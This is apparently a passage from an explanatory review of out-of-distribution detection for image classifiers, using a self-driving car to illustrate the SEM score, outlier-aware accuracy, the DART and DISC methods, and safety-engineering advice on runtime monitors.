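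To handle such data, Yang and colleagues proposed a score called SEM. It resembles the likelihood ratio that Ren and colleagues used to cancel backgrounds, but it works with a classifier's features. Let h be the features of the final layers, which contain both content and style. Let n be the mean and standard deviation of each filter's responses in the first layer, which mostly describe style. If content and style are independent, dividing p(h) by p(n) leaves only the probability of the content. With the sign reversed so that high values mark anomalies, the score is

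S(x) = log p(n) − log p(h).

Here is how the cancellation should work for the car, with invented values.

| Photograph | log p(n) | log p(h) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| known vehicle by day | −2 | −12 | 10 |
| known vehicle at night | −20 | −30 | 10 |
| unknown vehicle by day | −2 | −25 | 23 |
| unknown vehicle at night | −20 | −43 | 23 |

Darkness lowers both log-probabilities by 18, so it doesn't affect the score. In practice, content and style are not fully independent, because darkness can also hide a vehicle's outline.

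Yang and colleagues report that SEM greatly outperforms earlier detectors on their own benchmarks. It did much worse when Wang and colleagues tested it on new classes with an unchanged style. For networks trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other four, SEM's AUROC was 40.2%, compared with 91.8% for MSP. This test does not measure how well SEM tolerates a new style, but a full-spectrum detector also has to detect new classes when the style is unchanged.

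### Giving credit for correct handling

Instead of deciding in advance whether a night photograph is normal, Wang and colleagues' outlier-aware accuracy checks whether the classifier can label it. At a threshold λ, let A(λ) be the number of images that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly, and B(λ) the number that the detector flags and the classifier would have mislabelled. With N images in total, the measure is

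OAA(λ) = (A(λ) + B(λ)) / N.

Suppose the car's camera takes 100 photographs. The classifier labels 47 of 50 daytime pictures and 25 of 40 night pictures correctly, and the other 10 pictures show unknown vehicles. Without a detector, the system handles 72 of the 100 correctly. If a detector flags 8 of the unknown vehicles, 10 mislabelled night pictures and 6 correctly labelled pictures, the system accepts 66 correctly labelled pictures and flags 18 that the classifier would have got wrong. Its outlier-aware accuracy is therefore 84%.

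To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, Wang and colleagues average this accuracy over T thresholds:

mOAA = (1/T) Σ_t OAA(λ_t).

The paper describes 1 as a perfect result, but the average can't normally reach it, because most thresholds flag too many or too few images. If the thresholds are evenly spaced through the ranking, a perfect ranking of these 100 photographs averages 0.70, and a random one averages 0.50. With other error rates, the maximum never exceeds 0.75. Small differences in the average can therefore matter more than they seem to.

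Outlier-aware accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. Stopping needlessly for a familiar car lowers it as much as missing an unknown vehicle, so engineers can't use it to choose the right threshold for driving.

### Detecting new classes in changing weather

Fog affects known and unknown vehicles alike, but most tests of full-spectrum detection change the appearance of only the normal images. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied 15 types of artificial corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects, to both normal and out-of-distribution images at the highest severity, then measured how well detectors could separate the two groups. With ImageNet as the normal data, the 11 detectors that rely on stored information about the training set had an average AUROC of about 0.5, which is roughly chance level.

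| Detector | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 80.6% | 26.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |

ODIN is an older detector that rescales the logits and slightly adjusts each image before computing MSP. DART is the method Lee and colleagues propose.

A distance score can fall below 50% when fog shifts a feature by the same amount for known and unknown vehicles. Suppose that the feature averages 0 for known vehicles and 4 for unknown ones, and that fog lowers both averages by 6, to −6 and −2. The known vehicles are now farther from the training average of 0, so they look more anomalous, although the two groups are as far apart as before.

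DART avoids this by following both groups as they move. It stores two average feature vectors, or prototypes, one for known and one for unknown inputs. Images arrive in batches without labels, and the method works as follows:

1. For the first batch, it computes MSP and chooses the threshold that best divides the scores into two groups. The average features of the groups become the first prototypes.
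2. For each later image, it measures the distance d_K to the known prototype and d_U to the unknown one. The score, written so that high values mark anomalies, is S(x) = d_K / (d_K + d_U).
3. It divides the new batch into two groups by this score, leaves out extreme cases and averages the features of each group.
4. It moves each prototype part of the way towards the new average, so that one bad batch has only a limited effect.

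An image 3 units from the known prototype and 6 from the unknown one scores 0.33. An image 6 units from the known prototype and 2 from the unknown one scores 0.75. DART averages these scores over several layers because noise and blur damage different layers. It also regularly uses MSP to check whether the two prototypes have changed places. Without this check, some kinds of noise made it mix up the groups permanently.

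On altered ImageNet pictures, DART's AUROC was 9 percentage points above that of ODIN, the next best detector. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the share of unknown images that passed fell from 59.3% to 19.2%. With a CLIP model, DART's AUROC on altered images was 96.3%, compared with 84.2% for the best existing detector.

The gain was much smaller for unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-O, where DART reached 66.6% and the next best detector 65.8%. On texture images, DART reached 99.4%. It may therefore be responding to differences between image collections as well as to unfamiliar objects, much as Lee and Kang found for detectors fitted to example anomalies. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the competing method OODD had a higher AUROC on altered images, 83.6% against DART's 77.7%, but needed more memory and computation.

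DART assumes that known and unknown inputs undergo the same change, and that the unknown ones resemble each other. Lee and colleagues defend this by noting that a car may encounter a new type of vehicle but won't suddenly receive satellite images. Mixing unknown images from two sources did little harm, but mixing five sources lowered AUROC to 68.1%.

Half of the images in the main tests were unknown, a much larger share than a car would encounter. Very uneven batches can make the prototypes unstable, although Lee and colleagues report that tracking is reliable with only 1% unknown images if the prototypes are initialized well. A car's first batch might contain no unknown vehicles, but DART would still divide it into two groups.

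The method also resolves only part of the dispute. It is meant to accept a familiar car in fog even if the classifier mislabels it, so someone who wants to catch every error needs a second monitor.

### Naming the kind of change

A self-driving car might slow down in fog, keep its distance from an unknown vehicle, and switch to another sensor if its camera fails. Choosing the right response requires identifying the kind of change that has occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that a single score isn't enough to do this, and proves it for a general case.

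Suppose images a, b, c and d are equally likely, a and b have a score of 1, and c and d have a score of 2. If a becomes more common and b becomes rarer by the same amount, half of the scores are still 1 and half are still 2. The same is true if b becomes more common and a rarer. The two new image distributions differ from the original and from each other, but no test based on the score alone can distinguish between any of them.

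The proof shows that such distributions exist, but fog and new vehicles may not be among them. The same construction works for several scores at once whenever different images have the same value on every score. Adding more scores can still help in practice, because fewer images will match on all of them.

The paper's method, DISC, obtains these measurements from a diffusion model. At each of several noise levels σ, it compares the noisy image x_σ with the model's estimate of the clean one, D_σ(x_σ). For each measure of difference d^(m), this gives

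φ_σ^(m)(x) = d^(m)(x_σ, D_σ(x_σ)).

With 10 noise levels and 6 measures, for example, an image would have 60 numbers instead of one. The measures cover pixel errors, local structure, differences in the features of a pretrained network, the stability of internal responses, texture and spatial frequencies. Some don't use learned features, because a network trained to ignore texture might fail to detect a change in it.

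In the tests, DISC had to assign images to one of five kinds of anomaly. For CIFAR-10, these were adversarial images, mirrored photographs, photographs with a fifth of the pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. For ImageNet, they were three sets of difficult, unfamiliar or artificially altered photographs, plus CIFAR-10 images and handwritten digits. The table shows the share of correct assignments, both when an algorithm grouped the images without labels and when a small network learned from labelled examples. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

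| Measurements | CIFAR-10, no labels | CIFAR-10, labels | ImageNet, no labels | ImageNet, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 49.4% | 49.6% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Ten existing scores together | 49.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| Diffusion model, pixel error only | 39.7% | 38.2% | 32.8% | 39.1% |
| DISC | 51.2% | 71.3% | 47.8% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, DISC was hardly better than the existing scores combined. It was much better on ImageNet, but even with labelled examples it still assigned 38% of the images to the wrong kind. For ordinary detection, its AUROC on ImageNet was 74.0%, higher than that of the existing scores. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 82.6%, slightly lower than the Mahalanobis distance's 84.2%.

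The better results require labelled examples of every kind of anomaly, which an engineer won't have for an unforeseen fault. Without labels, DISC can group similar images, but someone still has to find out what each group contains and how many groups to expect. DISC may also be separating images by their source dataset, since CIFAR-10 counts as one of the anomalies for ImageNet although both contain cats and dogs. DISC runs the diffusion model at many noise levels, so it takes more computing time than an ordinary score.

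### What safety engineers recommend

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends settling these questions while specifying the whole system, before choosing a detector. Engineers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system has to work safely. A Chinese road sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it, even if the training data contain few examples. Engineers should then state a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate.

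This approach gives a reason to flag night driving even when the classifier labels every vehicle correctly. The review notes that an OOD input isn't necessarily unsafe, but if the evidence for a car's safety covers only daylight, nobody can guarantee its safety at night. If the evidence includes night driving, darkness alone is no reason for an alarm.

The review also recommends monitors that check several things at once, including the sensors, the context and the model's predictions. A blurred road sign and a sign of an unknown type may need different responses, such as a request for human help, a safe mode with reduced performance, or retraining. Monitors also have to detect changes over different periods, from warehouse lights failing in a second to the plants around a farm robot changing over weeks.

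Ideally, a monitor reacts only to changes that matter for the task. The review gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings may make its network uncertain, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to avoiding obstacles.

According to the review, a low rate of missed anomalies matters more than a high AUROC in safety-critical uses. The review also warns that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it. Even a detector that is right 99% of the time may not be safe enough, because the remaining 1% can include serious hazards. The review therefore calls for additional, redundant monitoring while the system is running.
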